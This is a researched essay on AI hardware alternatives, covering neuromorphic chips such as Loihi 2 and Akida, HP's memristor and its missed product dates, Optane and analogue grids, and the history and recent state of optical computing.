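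In April 2024 Intel delivered Hala Point, a machine with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and 1.15 billion neurons, to Sandia National Laboratories. Intel claimed that it could run conventional neural networks at up to 20 quadrillion operations per second, with an efficiency of more than 15 trillion operations per second per watt. Katti and colleagues compared that efficiency with 5.65 trillion for Nvidia's H100, which suggests that Loihi 2 is nearly three times as efficient.

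Intel's figure of 20 quadrillion operations a second must include skipped operations. Intel puts the machine's actual rate at a little over 380 trillion synapses a second, or about 0.76 quadrillion operations if each synapse counts as a multiplication and an addition. The test network had 14,784 layers and received random noise as input. Intel had removed nine-tenths of the weights, and only a tenth of the neurons were active at a time, so about one in a hundred of the original multiplications remained.

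At the machine's maximum power of 2,600 watts, this works out at about 0.3 trillion operations per watt for a network with no operations to skip. The H100 figure also assumes some skipping, and falls to about 2.8 trillion without it. Hala Point would therefore be roughly a tenth as efficient as an H100 on dense work. It could well be more efficient on very sparse work, but testing with random noise can't establish whether a useful network stays accurate with 99 percent of its multiplications removed.

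Large language models are also hard to fit on neuromorphic chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* lists 120 million synapses per Loihi 2 chip, so a model with 70 billion weights would fill nearly 600 chips. In 2025, Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a much smaller language model, with 370 million weights, to Loihi 2. In preliminary results, it ran up to three times as fast as a conventional model on a small, low-power GPU and used half the energy.

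### The Loihi 3 that Intel did not release

Several websites reported that Intel released a third chip, Loihi 3, in January 2026. Machine Herald (2026), whose article names a language model as its author, and TokenRing (2026), whose article was syndicated, both said it had 8 million neurons and 64 billion synapses. But in July 2026, Intel's *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities* still presented Loihi 2 as the company's neuromorphic chip. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2*, published in June 2026, also reports experiments on a single Loihi 2.

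The reported design is also hard to believe. At 8 bits each, 64 billion synapses would need 64 gigabytes of memory on the chip, more than Cerebras fits on a whole wafer. Intel almost certainly made no such release.

Intel remains interested in neuromorphic computing. *Intel targets silicon photonics, in-memory computing beyond GPUs* (Liang, 2026) reports that Intel's technology chief, Pushkar Ranade, included it in the company's roadmap in November. In *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026), chief executive Lip-Bu Tan says he wants to spend 10 to 15 years on a new architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one. On that schedule, a product would arrive in the late 2030s.

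Intel may no longer have the largest machine either. *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer* (Pereira, 2025) describes Darwin Monkey, which researchers at Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab built to simulate billions of neurons. Despite their size, none of these machines has been used regularly for commercial AI work.

### Where spikes do fit

Neuromorphic chips make the most sense next to a sensor that produces little data most of the time. The pixels in an event camera send a signal only when their brightness changes. If the camera is fixed and pointed at an empty corridor, it produces almost no data, so a spiking chip connected to it has little to process. Katti and colleagues expect the first real markets to be in such devices and in small robots, and cite an insect-sized drone in which a Loihi chip handled everything from the camera image to the motor commands.

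Some companies already sell chips for this work. According to the Nextness blog *Neuromorphic Computing in 2026* (2026), customers in the car and defence industries are buying Akida, a chip from the Australian company BrainChip, and the Swiss firm SynSense aims its Xylo chip at hearing aids and health monitors. The Dutch company Innatera makes microcontrollers that process sensor data with spikes. These products are niche at most. BrainChip's revenue for 2024 was only about $0.4 million, and it lost about $24 million.

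The energy savings can be large, but they depend on which chip is used for comparison. Carl Chemnitz and Malik Ermis compared Akida with an Nvidia GTX 1080 in a 2025 bachelor's thesis, which BrainChip investors quote in the forum thread *BRN Discussion Ongoing*. Akida used 99.5 percent less energy to recognise handwritten digits and took 1.6 milliseconds, versus 7 for the GPU. On a larger network that finds objects in pictures, Akida still used at least 96 percent less energy but took 161 milliseconds, versus 74 for the GPU. The GTX 1080 is a desktop gaming card from 2016 and is unsuitable for a battery-powered sensor. A small tensor accelerator of the kind used in phones would be a much tougher comparison.

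Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain’s Emotion Waves* (2026) describes a spiking design that reads emotions from brain waves in 18 microseconds, using a fortieth of the energy of standard neural networks. A product designer would still want to know how it compares with the best cheap chip for the job, running the best small network.

### Did spiking algorithms get a fair chance?

Advocates of neuromorphic chips reply that the hardware has never had algorithms suited to it. Researchers spent years improving networks that ran well on GPUs and gave spiking networks far less attention, an effect known as the hardware lottery. Katti and colleagues name software, training and a shortage of suitable tasks as the main obstacles for Loihi 2 and for SpiNNaker2, a rival sold by the German company SpiNNcloud.

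Spiking networks are hard to train with the usual method, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the network's error. A spiking neuron fires only when its total input reaches a threshold, so a tiny change seldom affects its output, and the method usually can't determine which way to adjust the weight. Researchers now replace the sudden jump at the threshold with a smooth curve during training. This works fairly well, but they mostly do it on GPUs.

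The reply is partly right, since poor results in 2014 did not prove that better methods were impossible. But it explains the twelve years since then less well. Shaw and colleagues counted more than 200 collaborators on TrueNorth, and Intel's research community had over 200 member groups by 2024. Conventional neural network research also started with modest resources. Its early gains came from graphics cards made for games, and most researchers joined only after AlexNet. Spiking networks have not had a success comparable to AlexNet on a task that many people cared about.

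Tobi Delbruck, a neuromorphic engineer at ETH Zurich who appears in IBM's 2014 team photograph, writes in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (January 2026) that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back" while ordinary digital chips kept improving. He expects phones, wearables and robots to adopt the principle of skipping work when nothing changes, and recommends building robot brains from the AI processors that phone makers already mass-produce.

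## Why did the memristor miss its dates?

TrueNorth and Loihi store their networks' weights in ordinary memory circuits, which need several transistors for each bit. In 2008, researchers at HP announced a much smaller component, the memristor, that might hold a whole weight by itself. HP planned to sell it first as a replacement for flash, the memory that stores photos and apps on phones. The company hoped to have products on the market in 2013, but none had appeared by December 2026.

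### A resistor that remembers

A memristor is a resistor whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it, whereas an ordinary resistor has a fixed resistance. Current in one direction lowers the resistance, and current in the other raises it. The resistance stays the same when the power goes off, so a memristor can store a value that a circuit reads later by measuring the resistance.

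Leon Chua, an engineer at Berkeley, proposed the memristor in 1971 without having one. Hayes (2011), in *The Memristor*, explains his reasoning. Circuit theory uses four quantities (voltage, current, charge and magnetic flux), which make six pairs. Engineers had equations for five of the pairs, and Chua supplied one for the sixth, charge and flux. In terms of voltage and current, it becomes

voltage = M(q) × current

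This is Ohm's law, except that the resistance M varies with q, the total charge that has flowed through the component so far.

HP's device was a film of titanium dioxide, about 5 nanometres thick, between two platinum contacts. One layer of the film lacked some of its oxygen atoms and conducted well, while the other was nearly an insulator. The gaps left by the missing oxygen carry a positive charge, so a voltage pushes them through the film and moves the boundary between the layers. Strukov, Snider and colleagues calculated in *The missing memristor found* (2008) that the effect is a million times stronger in a film a thousand times thinner, so it matters mainly in very small components.

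Strukov and colleagues' simplest model also shows why a memristor may make a poor memory. In one of their examples, the film is 10 nanometres thick and its highest resistance is 160 times its lowest. By their formula, 1 volt would switch it in about 0.8 seconds, and 0.1 volts in about 8 seconds. A useful memory must switch millions of times faster than that, yet keep its data for years while circuits read it with small voltages. They noted that under strong electric fields, the gaps can stop moving in proportion to the voltage, so that weak voltages barely disturb the data. Even so, they described the likely product as "semi-non-volatile" memory, meaning that it would not keep data indefinitely without power. They also named a second application, learning networks with memristors as the synapses.

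Critics soon disputed that HP had found anything new. Strukov and colleagues acknowledged that reports of similar switching went back nearly 50 years, and their main claim was that Chua's theory explained it. *The Missing Memristor has Not been Found* (Vongehr and Meng, 2015) replied that Chua's device needed magnetism, whereas HP's would work in a world without magnetism. *Fundamental Issues and Problems in the Realization of Memristors* (Meuffels and Soni, 2012) argued that HP's model broke a basic law on the minimum energy needed to process information. *The case for rejecting the memristor as a fundamental circuit element* (Abraham, 2018) denied that either Chua's or HP's version was fundamental. The references in *An experimental demonstration of the memristor test* (2021) include a 2019 paper titled "Real memristor found" and its retraction.

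The argument continues, and *Analysis and Applications of Neuromorphic Memristors in Artificial Intelligence Computing*, a review from August 2026, still credits HP with confirming Chua's prediction. The dispute had little bearing on HP's schedule, because a component can store data whatever it is called. The history of the effect was more relevant, because researchers had seen such switching since the 1960s and nobody had yet turned it into a mass-market memory.

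### Multiplying with a grid

Designers usually arrange memristors in a grid, with one at each crossing of a horizontal and a vertical wire. The grid can store bits, and it can also multiply a stored matrix by a list of numbers without moving the matrix.

Ohm's law says that the current through a component equals the voltage times the conductance, which is the inverse of resistance. Each memristor's conductance represents a weight, and the voltages on the horizontal wires represent the inputs. Suppose the inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and the two memristors in a column have conductances of 10 and 20 microsiemens. Their currents are 0.2 × 10 = 2 microamperes and 0.1 × 20 = 2 microamperes. Both currents flow into the same vertical wire, which carries their sum, 4 microamperes. A second column with conductances of 30 and 5 microsiemens would carry 6.5 microamperes at the same time. Conductance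 cannot be negative, so a negative weight requires two memristors, with the current through one subtracted from the current through the other.

A large grid does thousands of multiplications at once, and since the weights stay in place, it avoids the bandwidth limit that slows GPUs. But the answer is only as accurate as the components. If the first memristor has a conductance of 11 instead of 10, the column carries 4.2 microamperes, an error of 5 percent. Memristors from the same wafer differ, and one device may end up with a slightly different conductance each time a circuit sets it. The conductance then drifts as atoms move.

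Rewriting wears memristors out. In 2011, *Memristors*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that a device at Rice University lasted for 10,000 rewrites. Training can adjust a weight hundreds of thousands of times, so a grid of memristors with that endurance would suit inference much better than training.

The rest of the computer works with digital numbers, so the chip must convert every input to a voltage and every output current back to a number. A grid with N rows and N columns needs 2N conversions for N² multiplications:

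conversion energy per multiplication = 2 × energy per conversion ÷ N

If each conversion takes 1 picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), a 64 by 64 grid uses about 0.03 picojoules per multiplication on conversion, and an 8 by 8 grid uses 0.25. In 2014 Mark Horowitz of Stanford put the energy of a digital 8-bit multiplication at about 0.2 picojoules, and newer factories have since reduced it. The 8 by 8 grid therefore uses more energy on conversion alone than a digital circuit uses for the whole multiplication. Processors that calculate with light also need energy for conversion.

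Larger grids do more multiplications per conversion but need more precise converters, which use more energy. The exact sum of 64 products of 8-bit numbers can take 22 bits, while an 8-bit converter distinguishes only 256 levels. Long wires also lose voltage, so memristors at the far end receive weaker inputs. These problems affect analogue computing much more than storage, where a circuit only has to tell a high resistance from a low one.

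### HP's forecasts

HP gave dates only for using memristors as storage. On 31 August 2010, *HP, Hynix to Commercialize the Memristor* (LaPedus, 2010) reported that HP would develop memristor memory with Hynix, a South Korean chipmaker. Hynix, now SK hynix, hoped that one type of memory could do the work of flash, hard drives and DRAM, a computer's fast main memory (SK hynix, 2010). Engadget reported that Stan Williams, who led the research at HP, hoped to see memristor memory in consumer products within three years, at about the price of flash. He stressed that this was not a commitment.

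Williams sounded more confident at a conference in October 2011. OFweek's *取代NAND闪存,惠普和海力士拟于2013年推出忆阻器* (2011), which reprints a report from EE Times, quotes his plan to launch a flash replacement in the summer of 2013. According to CDRinfo's *HP Hopes To Replace Flash And SSD With Memristor Memory by 2013* (2011), a replacement for DRAM would follow in three to four years. Williams said the team was "way ahead" of its expectations. But Mearian's *HP set to release NAND flash replacement in 18 months* reports that an HP spokeswoman called products by the end of 2013 a goal, not a promise.

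| Date of forecast | What HP expected | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | Memory in consumer products by about August 2013 | No product |
| October 2011 | A rival to flash in summer 2013; officially, a goal of late 2013 | No product |
| Mid-2012 | "Technologically viable" memory by the end of 2013, which the press took to mean products in 2014 at the earliest | No product |
| June 2014 | Memory chips by 2016, and a new computer, The Machine, by 2020 | In June 2015 HP switched the prototype to DRAM |
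| November 2016 | Some form of new memory in 2018 or 2019; no date for The Machine | Still no memristor product |

Later accounts give inconsistent dates. Scientific American's *Transistor Successor Set to Bring on "The Machine" Age Soon* (2014) says HP's 2010 prediction was for 2014, which makes the delay look a year shorter than it was. The same article says The Machine's design would reach products in 2019, while Physics Today's *HP plans to sell memristor-based computers by 2020* (2014) gives 2020. The 2014 date in the third row comes from TechSpot, but Williams had said only when the technology would be viable, without naming a date for products. eeNews Europe's *HP, Hynix delay memristor debut* treated his statement as a delay from summer to the end of 2013.

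In June 2014 HP presented The Machine as a replacement for existing computer designs, built around a vast pool of memristor memory. A year later Engadget (2015) reported that The Machine would use DRAM instead, although HP's researchers had insisted that only memristors would do. "We way over-associated this with the memristor," said Martin Fink, the head of HP's laboratories. HP split in 2015, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which took over the project, completed a prototype the next year. TOP500's *HPE Unveils Prototype of The Machine* noted that the prototype contained no memristors.

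### Did Hynix have a reason to go slowly?

In *How Atomic Scale Devices Are Transforming Electronics* (Brown, 2012), Williams said that "the science and technology are the easy part." He estimated that development costs at least ten times as much as research, and that bringing a product to market costs ten times as much again, which would make research about 1 percent of the total. He added that any chip factory could make memristors "tomorrow", but that timing was the difficulty. Hynix was a large maker of flash memory, and memristors would reduce its flash sales.

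The Register's *RIP HPE's The Machine product, 2014-2016* (2016) later gave this some support. It reported HPE's explanation that Hynix had spent most of its investment budget on conventional memory, leaving too little for memristors. HP could not easily make up the shortfall because it no longer made chips. It wanted to buy memristors for its computers and depended on another company to build the factory.

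But fear of losing flash sales can't have been the main obstacle. Samsung and Toshiba sold more flash than Hynix, so a faster, cheaper memory would have let Hynix take their customers. HP's agreement with Hynix also allowed HP to work with other manufacturers. If memristors had been ready to manufacture, a company with no flash business to protect would have had good reason to make them.

The technical record also contradicts Williams. In 2014, two years after Williams called the science easy, HP's chief architect Kirk Bresniker told Scientific American that the company was still searching for the right combination of elements and the right manufacturing process. The Register's *Never-never chip tech Memristor shuffles closer to death row* reported in June 2016 that Hynix had failed to produce affordable, reliable chips. A year later, Scientific American's *HPE Debuts Its Next-Gen Computer*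 found that nobody knew how to make reliable memristors in large numbers. The conflict of interest probably slowed work on a hard problem, but HP did not have a finished product for its partner to hold back.

### A new memory that did ship

Intel and Micron both sold flash, but on 28 July 2015 they announced a rival to it, 3D XPoint, a memory that kept data without power and was "up to 1,000 times faster" than flash (Intel and Micron, 2015). Like HP's design, it put a storage cell at each crossing of a grid of wires. Each chip held 128 gigabits, or 16 gigabytes, and the companies said it was already in production. Intel did not disclose the storage material, which outside analysts identified as a glass that changes between ordered and disordered states. Chua counts such memories as memristors, so by his definition a memristor did reach the market.

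Products arrived in 2017 under the name Optane. The first drives completed a request in about 10 microseconds, roughly a tenth of the time a good flash drive took, so most of the thousandfold advantage disappeared once the memory was inside a complete drive. According to Gwennap (2022), in *Intel Finally Gives Up on Optane*, Optane was two years late, too expensive to replace flash in most storage and too slow to replace a server's main memory. It never sold enough to pay for its unusual manufacturing process.

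Micron left the partnership in 2021. In July 2022 Intel announced that it would wind down Optane and took a $559 million charge, on top of an estimated $7 billion in earlier losses. The two companies had their own factories, a working chip and server customers, but they still could not make the new memory cheap enough while flash and DRAM kept improving. HP would have faced the same problem even after it solved its manufacturing problem. The Register had warned that HPE might be the only buyer of memristor chips, which would have kept their price high.

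### What survived

Resistive memory, the broader family that includes HP's device, did find customers. Panasonic began mass-producing a small processor with 64 kilobytes of it in August 2013, the summer HP had originally targeted. Larger manufacturers took longer. According to DIGITIMES's *Infineon to use TSMC 28nm RRAM technology for next-generation automotive MCU*, TSMC's version entered volume production in 2021, and the German chipmaker Infineon chose a newer version for its car processors.

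These chips store their program in resistive memory instead of a small block of flash, on the same piece of silicon as the processor. TechInsights' *Summary* of Nordic Semiconductor's nRF54L15, a Bluetooth chip, puts the memory's capacity at 1.5 megabytes. Storing a language model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take nearly 47,000 of these chips.

Nordic Semiconductor's manual for a related chip shows how engineers handle the memory's weaknesses. According to its *NVM* page, the memory allows unlimited reads but a restricted number of writes. The page on the memory's control circuit, *RRAMC*, describes built-in error correction that repairs up to two wrong bits in each block of 128. An analogue grid can't use error correction in the same way, because it adds the currents together before any circuit can check the individual cells.

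Some companies tried analogue computing with memory that already worked. Mythic, a Texas start-up, stored neural-network weights in flash cells and multiplied by adding their currents, much as Intel's ETANN had done around 1990. Its 2021 chip, the M1076, held 80 million weights and had a peak of 25 trillion operations a second at 3 to 4 watts. Its peak efficiency was two to three times that of Nvidia's later H100, despite a much older manufacturing process. But the chip held far too few weights for large models, and Mythic ran out of money in November 2022, before it had meaningful sales. New investors rescued it, and in December 2025 it raised $125 million and said its future chips would be a hundred times as energy-efficient as GPUs. Mythic is niche at most, and its progress is little evidence about memristors, since it uses flash, which they were supposed to replace.

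Laboratory results have improved. In 2023 IBM tested a chip with 64 analogue grids of phase-change memory, the type that Optane's cells resemble. It scored 92.8 percent on the CIFAR-10 photographs, slightly above the conventional result that IBM had compared TrueNorth with seven years earlier. In October 2025, researchers at Peking University used resistive memory to solve sets of equations with 24-bit precision, which analogue circuits had seldom approached. One circuit found a rough answer, and others measured the remaining error, which the system then corrected in a few rounds. The researchers estimated that the method could be 1,000 times as fast as digital processors, but they solved matrices of only 16 by 16 and intended the method for wireless networks.

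In 2025, IBM researchers used models closer to current AI, retraining language models with up to 3.8 billion weights to tolerate the errors of analogue chips. The models did about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights. The researchers simulated these errors on ordinary computers, so the test shows that models can tolerate them but not that an analogue chip can run such models cheaply.

### When to stop believing the dates

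The best early warning came in 2011, before the first deadline, when Intel's technology chief, Justin Rattner, told Communications of the ACM that people should be "very suspicious" of anyone who promoted a new memory before building a large chip. Intel favoured a competing technology, but outsiders could check for themselves that HP had published measurements of only single devices and small arrays, not a large memory chip. Around the same time, HotHardware's *HP Labs Improves Next-Generation Memristor Technology* reported that HP had only just mapped the chemical changes inside its own device.

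Rattner's test is more useful for ruling products out than for predicting which will succeed. SanDisk and Toshiba presented a 32-gigabit resistive memory chip in February 2013 but never sold it, and 3D XPoint passed the test easily.

By mid-2012 a forecaster had a second reason for doubt, because the target had become vaguer. It had also moved by a few months, but that is common in chipmaking. In October 2011 Williams expected to have a product on the market. About nine months later he expected something "technologically viable" by the end of 2013, with the launch depending on the market, so HP could have met the new target without selling anything.

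The forecasts of June 2014 deserved little weight. Since August 2010, HP's expected date for memristor memory had slipped from about August 2013 to 2016, or eight to ten months per year. If that pattern had continued, the memory would have arrived anywhere from 2018 to the 2030s, depending on which month of 2016 HP meant. Bresniker's admission that the materials were still undecided was a stronger reason to expect delay, because a factory can't prepare for production until the materials are chosen.

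Forecasters should have been even more doubtful about the use of memristors in AI, and from the start. Analogue computing needs more uniform devices than storage does, so it would probably come later. Chua told Communications of the ACM in 2011 that intelligent machines made from memristors belonged to "the next 50 years, not the next 10." Williams said in 2012 that it would be 20 years before anyone needed computers that worked more like a brain.

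## Why did optical computers not arrive when optical links did?

In late January 1990, AT&T's Bell Laboratories demonstrated a machine that processed data with beams of light. Its researchers expected later versions to run faster than most supercomputers. Optical fibres already carried long-distance telephone calls by then. Light now carries data over most of the longer connections in data centres, including many between AI chips, but it does almost none of the arithmetic.

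### Why light carries data well and computes badly

In a computer, signals have to affect one another. An "and" gate outputs a 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so the effect of one input must depend on the other. Landauer (1970), a physicist at IBM, explained in *The Future Evolution of the Computer* that electrons suit this job because they carry charge. A small charge on one part of a transistor can control a much larger current through another. Light has no charge, so two crossing beams normally pass straight through each other, and making one switch the other takes special materials and intense light. Landauer reported that every known design for purely optical logic needed very high energies.

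The same property helps a link, because beams can cross without mixing up their data. Light also fades far less over distance. According to *The physics of optical computing* (McMahon, 2023), electrical signals at 10 gigahertz lose strength about 10,000 times as fast as light does.

Light can save energy too. To send a bit along a wire, a chip has to charge the whole wire. If the wire has a capacitance of 2 picofarads per centimetre, charging 1 centimetre of it to 1 volt takes about 2 picojoules, and 2 centimetres takes twice as much. Miller explains in *Are optical transistors the logical next step?* (2010) that a beam only has to charge the detector at the far end, so the energy hardly depends on distance. The light source and detector also use energy, so light saves energy only when the distance is long enough.

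The speed of light is a popular but poor argument for optical computing. Time's *Harnessing The Speed of Light* said in 1990 that photons travel about ten times as fast as electrons, but the speed of the signal matters, not the speed of the electrons. McMahon puts signal speed at roughly 40 percent of the speed of light in a vacuum, both in silicon light channels and in circuit board wires.

### The first wave

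IBM spent four years and $100 million in the 1960s on switches driven by laser beams. Time reports that the switches used too much energy and often overheated. Interest revived in the 1980s. Scientific American's *The Optical Computer* (1983) suggested that a computer based on light might do a trillion operations a second, and announced that researchers had built an optical version of the transistor. Keyes (2009) recalls in *The Long-lived Transistor* that the New York Times ran the headline "Light, Not Electricity, Key to New Computers" on 22 October 1985.

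AT&T's machine came out of a five-year project led by Alan Huang. Its switches were symmetric self-electro-optic effect devices (S-SEEDs), which David Miller and his colleagues at Bell Labs had developed. Each switch has two light-sensitive diodes connected in series, with a beam shining on each. The diode under the brighter beam produces more current, which shifts the voltage between the two, making one more transparent and the other more opaque. A second pair of beams, equal in brightness, then passes through the diodes and comes out unequal, and this difference carries the signal to the next switch. Because light beams interact only weakly with each other, the S-SEED uses electric charge inside each switch to let one pair of beams control the next.

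*AT&T Launches Optical Processing Prototype* (Copeland, 1990) describes a machine with four arrays of 32 S-SEEDs each, connected by lenses and masks instead of wiring. It ran at a million cycles a second, slower than most personal computers, according to Tech Monitor. Copeland credits it with simple addition and subtraction, while Time says that it could only count and had no permanent memory. The engineers' own paper, *Optical digital processor using arrays of symmetric self-electrooptic effect devices* (Prise, Craft and colleagues, 1991), lists two shift registers, which move bits along a row, and a decoder, so Time's more modest description seems closer.

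The forecasts were much grander. AT&T predicted speeds of several hundred million cycles a second in the near future and, eventually, the capacity to handle a thousand times as much information as conventional designs. It suggested uses in speech and vision recognition. Huang also expected about 30 percent of supercomputers to have optical interconnections by 1995.

Other researchers were using light for neural networks. Psaltis and Qiao (1990), in *Perspectives on the '80s*, described a two-layer network at the California Institute of Technology that read handwritten letters. Holograms in two crystals stored the weights and steered the light from one layer to the next. The network had 100 inputs, about 90,000 middle units and 26 outputs, one for each letter. It recognised all 104 characters from its training but only 60 percent of 520 new ones. Guessing would have scored 4 percent.

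Psaltis and Qiao calculated that this hardware could do a trillion multiplications a second, because it had about 10 million connections and its light modulators could respond in as little as 10 microseconds. But about four-fifths of those connections were in the first layer, which had random weights. Training that layer too would have required recording thousands of holograms in each crystal, which nobody yet knew how to do.

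### Keyes's list and Miller's

Robert Keyes, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, published a test for new computer devices in *Science* on 11 October 1985, eleven days before the New York Times headline. Spencer (1986) summarised the test in *computer devices* for an online discussion group.

Keyes began with the fact that every circuit degrades its signals. A digital machine can treat 0.99 as 1, but small errors add up over many steps, so each device has to restore the signal to a standard level, which takes amplification. Each device also has to work despite being one of thousands made at once, no two identical, and despite aging and warming up. High gain, meaning that a small input controls a large output, keeps a device working despite such differences. Keyes (1992), in *The Future of Solid-State Electronics*, added that a transistor gets its output level from a voltage that the whole machine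 shares. He saw no practical way to distribute a comparable standard for light.

Existing optical devices did badly on Keyes's list. They had poor gain and variable outputs, had to be made precisely to work, and let signals leak from output to input. Keyes was not surprised that few people had even tried to build a ring oscillator, a loop of a few gates and about the simplest circuit there is.

Miller, who had moved from Bell Labs to Stanford, drew up a similar list for optical logic in 2010, based partly on Keyes's. The table combines the two lists and applies them to AT&T's machine.

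| Requirement | On whose list | AT&T's machine and its S-SEEDs |
|---|---|---|
| An output can drive the next device's input | Miller; implied by Keyes | Met: the arrays drove one another in a loop |
| One output can feed at least two inputs | Both | Just met: each switch drove two |
| Each step restores the signal level | Both | Met: fresh beams carry each result |
| Outputs do not leak back into inputs | Both | Largely met: the strong output comes after the weak input |
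| No exact tuning | Both | Met: only the ratio of two beams matters |
| Signal loss does not change a 1 into a 0 | Miller | Met if both beams lose the same share |
| Several inputs per gate, and the ability to invert a signal | Keyes; Miller requires complete logic | Met: the S-SEED can act as a NOR or NAND gate |
| Switching both ways without a separate reset | Keyes | Partly met: logic gates needed a preset pulse |
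| Cheap mass production | Keyes | Not shown: the machine had 128 switches |
| High speed at low power | Both | Not shown for a large system |

Before the announcement, *Symmetric Self-Electrooptic Effect Device* (Lentine, Hinton and colleagues, 1989) had already reported that the S-SEED did not need the exact settings that most earlier optical switches did, and that it could perform NOR, OR, NAND and AND functions. Miller wrote in 2010 that apparently only one device had ever met the qualitative criteria well enough for large logic systems. He meant the S-SEED, which he had helped to invent, but his article argued against most optical logic, so vanity probably doesn't explain the claim.

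### What the 1985 test predicted

Using his list, Keyes correctly predicted that the optical switches of 1985 would not lead to a useful computer. He also judged other rivals to the silicon transistor well. He doubted that tunnel diodes or superconducting switches would work for large systems, and he expected gallium arsenide to keep its niche in radio equipment but not to displace silicon in general.

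The list did not rule out AT&T's machine, because the S-SEED was a newer device that met most of the requirements earlier optical switches had failed. A forecaster who checked only those requirements in January 1990 would have become more optimistic about optical computing. The reasons for doubt were mass production and power, the last two rows of the table.

*Optical Digital Computers* (1990), a Bell Labs status report from the week of the announcement, said that the gates had reached 2 billion cycles a second but needed too much laser power for a large array to run at that speed. Lentine, Chirovsky and colleagues (1989), in *Energy scaling and subnanosecond switching of symmetric self-electrooptic effect devices*, had measured 3.6 picojoules to switch the smallest S-SEED optical switch. The team planned arrays of 2,048 switches (64 by 32). At 3.6 picojoules per switch, each array would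 have needed about 15 watts of light to run at 2 billion cycles a second, more than 700 times the power of the two 10-milliwatt lasers that each array had in the demonstration.

Electronic gates used a similar amount of energy at first. One that charged 0.1 picofarads to 5 volts, plausible figures for 1990, used about 2.5 picojoules. But transistors kept shrinking, and by 2010 Miller put the energy of a silicon logic operation at around a femtojoule, a few thousand times less than the S-SEED of 1989. Optical gates could not make up for this with higher speed. *Optical logic?*, Miller's Stanford University page, explains that transistors can already switch in about a picosecond. Engineers run large chips far more slowly mainly because the chips would otherwise melt, so an optical gate that used more energy would have to run even more slowly.

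Keyes's test did not cover how well light would do in links. The best forecast of that on the announcement date came from another IBM employee, research director Jim McGroddy. Tech Monitor reported that he had told the Wall Street Journal that light was good for transmission and connections but not much else. IBM sold electronic computers, which may have biased him, but its abandoned project from the 1960s gave him a reason for the opinion. Joseph Goodman, a pioneer of optical computing who had taught Huang, told Time that the first commercial general-purpose optical computer would appear "between the year 2000 and infinity".

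The test also did not cover analogue arithmetic, where a neural network can tolerate small errors that would be unacceptable in a spreadsheet. The second wave of optical computing, after 2015, used analogue arithmetic.

### Multiplying with light

An optical multiplier represents an input as the brightness of a beam and a weight as the share of light that a pixel lets through. A beam of brightness 0.8 dims to 0.4 when it passes through a half-transparent pixel. If a lens directs that beam and another of brightness 0.3 onto the same detector, the detector registers their sum, 0.7. A grid of pixels can multiply a whole matrix by a list of numbers in one pass of light. Many start-ups do the same on a chip, where light travels through narrow channels and tiny interferometers set the weights.

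McMahon asks where such a machine could beat electronics, and lists eleven features of light that a designer could use. He thinks that three of them matter most:

- **Bandwidth.** Light offers a range of frequencies about 100,000 times as wide as the few gigahertz at which electronic processors run, so it could carry many calculations at once in different colours.
- **Parallelism in space.** A light modulator can have 10 million pixels. On a flat chip, however, electronics has the advantage, with about 10 billion transistors per square centimetre against a million optical components. Light does better when it travels through three-dimensional space.
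- **Very low losses.** Light can pass through a lens or a grid of pixels with almost no loss of energy, and the calculation happens on the way.

The other eight are low-loss transmission, beams that can cross, beams that can be redirected quickly, signals that are easy to copy and add, travel in one direction, physical processes that settle on the solution to an optimisation problem, single-photon detection at room temperature, and wave interference. A successful design would probably have to combine several of the eleven. McMahon's group built a multiplier that did more than 500,000 multiplications in one pass of light, but its slow inputs and outputs left it many orders of magnitude behind an electronic processor.

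As with a grid of memristors, the overhead of converting data falls as the matrix grows. McMahon estimates that an optical multiplier would probably need matrices larger than 10,000 by 10,000 to beat electronics in speed or energy. His most promising near-term design uses a matrix of about that size and multiplies the whole matrix once every nanosecond. That is 2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 100 times the 8-bit peak of an H100. Analogue computers seldom exceed about 10 bits of precision, but that is enough for 8-bit inference.

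A large language model would still be awkward to run, because a matrix of that size holds 100 million weights and a model with 70 billion would fill 700 of them. The operator would need hundreds of multipliers or would have to keep loading new weights from electronic memory, which is worthwhile only with large batches.

McMahon therefore advises designers not to compete directly with digital processors on data that is already electronic. He expects optical multipliers to beat them first where the input is light. For instance, an optical network in front of a camera could process the scene before a sensor records it.

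### Processors built in 2025 and 2026

The strongest result on familiar AI tasks is from a processor that Lightmatter, a Boston start-up, described in *Nature* in April 2025. It ran standard image-recognition and text-processing networks and played Atari games, and its accuracy was close to that of digital chips on many tasks. The processor has four optical multipliers, each for a 128 by 128 matrix, and uses a 16-bit format in which groups of numbers share a scale.

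Lightmatter's processor peaked at 65.5 trillion operations a second at 78 watts, or 0.84 trillion per watt. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, reaches about 0.78 trillion per watt at 16 bits, and the H100 about 1.4 trillion. Lightmatter had matched the efficiency of a five-year-old GPU at a fifth of its speed. Its matrices were also only about one-eightieth as wide as McMahon's threshold, so his analysis would predict no advantage.

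Microsoft published its analogue optical computer in the same journal that September. Light does the multiplications and analogue electronics does the rest. The signal loops between them until it settles, without being converted to digital form on each pass. The prototype had 256 weights, and reached 4,096 by handling parts of a problem in turn. It classified small pictures of digits and clothes, and solved small problems in medical imaging and finance. Microsoft projected that a much larger version would perform 500 trillion operations per second per watt at 8 bits, over 100 times the efficiency of current GPUs. The prototype shows that the method works, but is far too small to test that projection.

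Q.ANT, a German company, has gone further towards a product. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich installed Q.ANT's processor in 2025. The company advertises 16-bit numbers with 99.7 percent accuracy. If that means an error of 0.3 percent, the real precision is only about 8 bits. Peddie's *Is a paradigm change needed to realize AGI?* reports that Q.ANT also claims 30 times the energy efficiency of conventional chips. Peddie describes the company's targets as physics simulation and certain unusual AI models, so it is not competing to run chatbots.

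### From processors to links

Lightmatter puts most of its commercial effort into Passage, a layer of light channels that connects chips. The company started in 2017 to build an optical processor and added Passage later. In October 2024 it raised $400 million, mainly to bring Passage to data centres. In March 2025, nine days before the *Nature* paper appeared, it announced a version of Passage that could carry 114 trillion bits a second.

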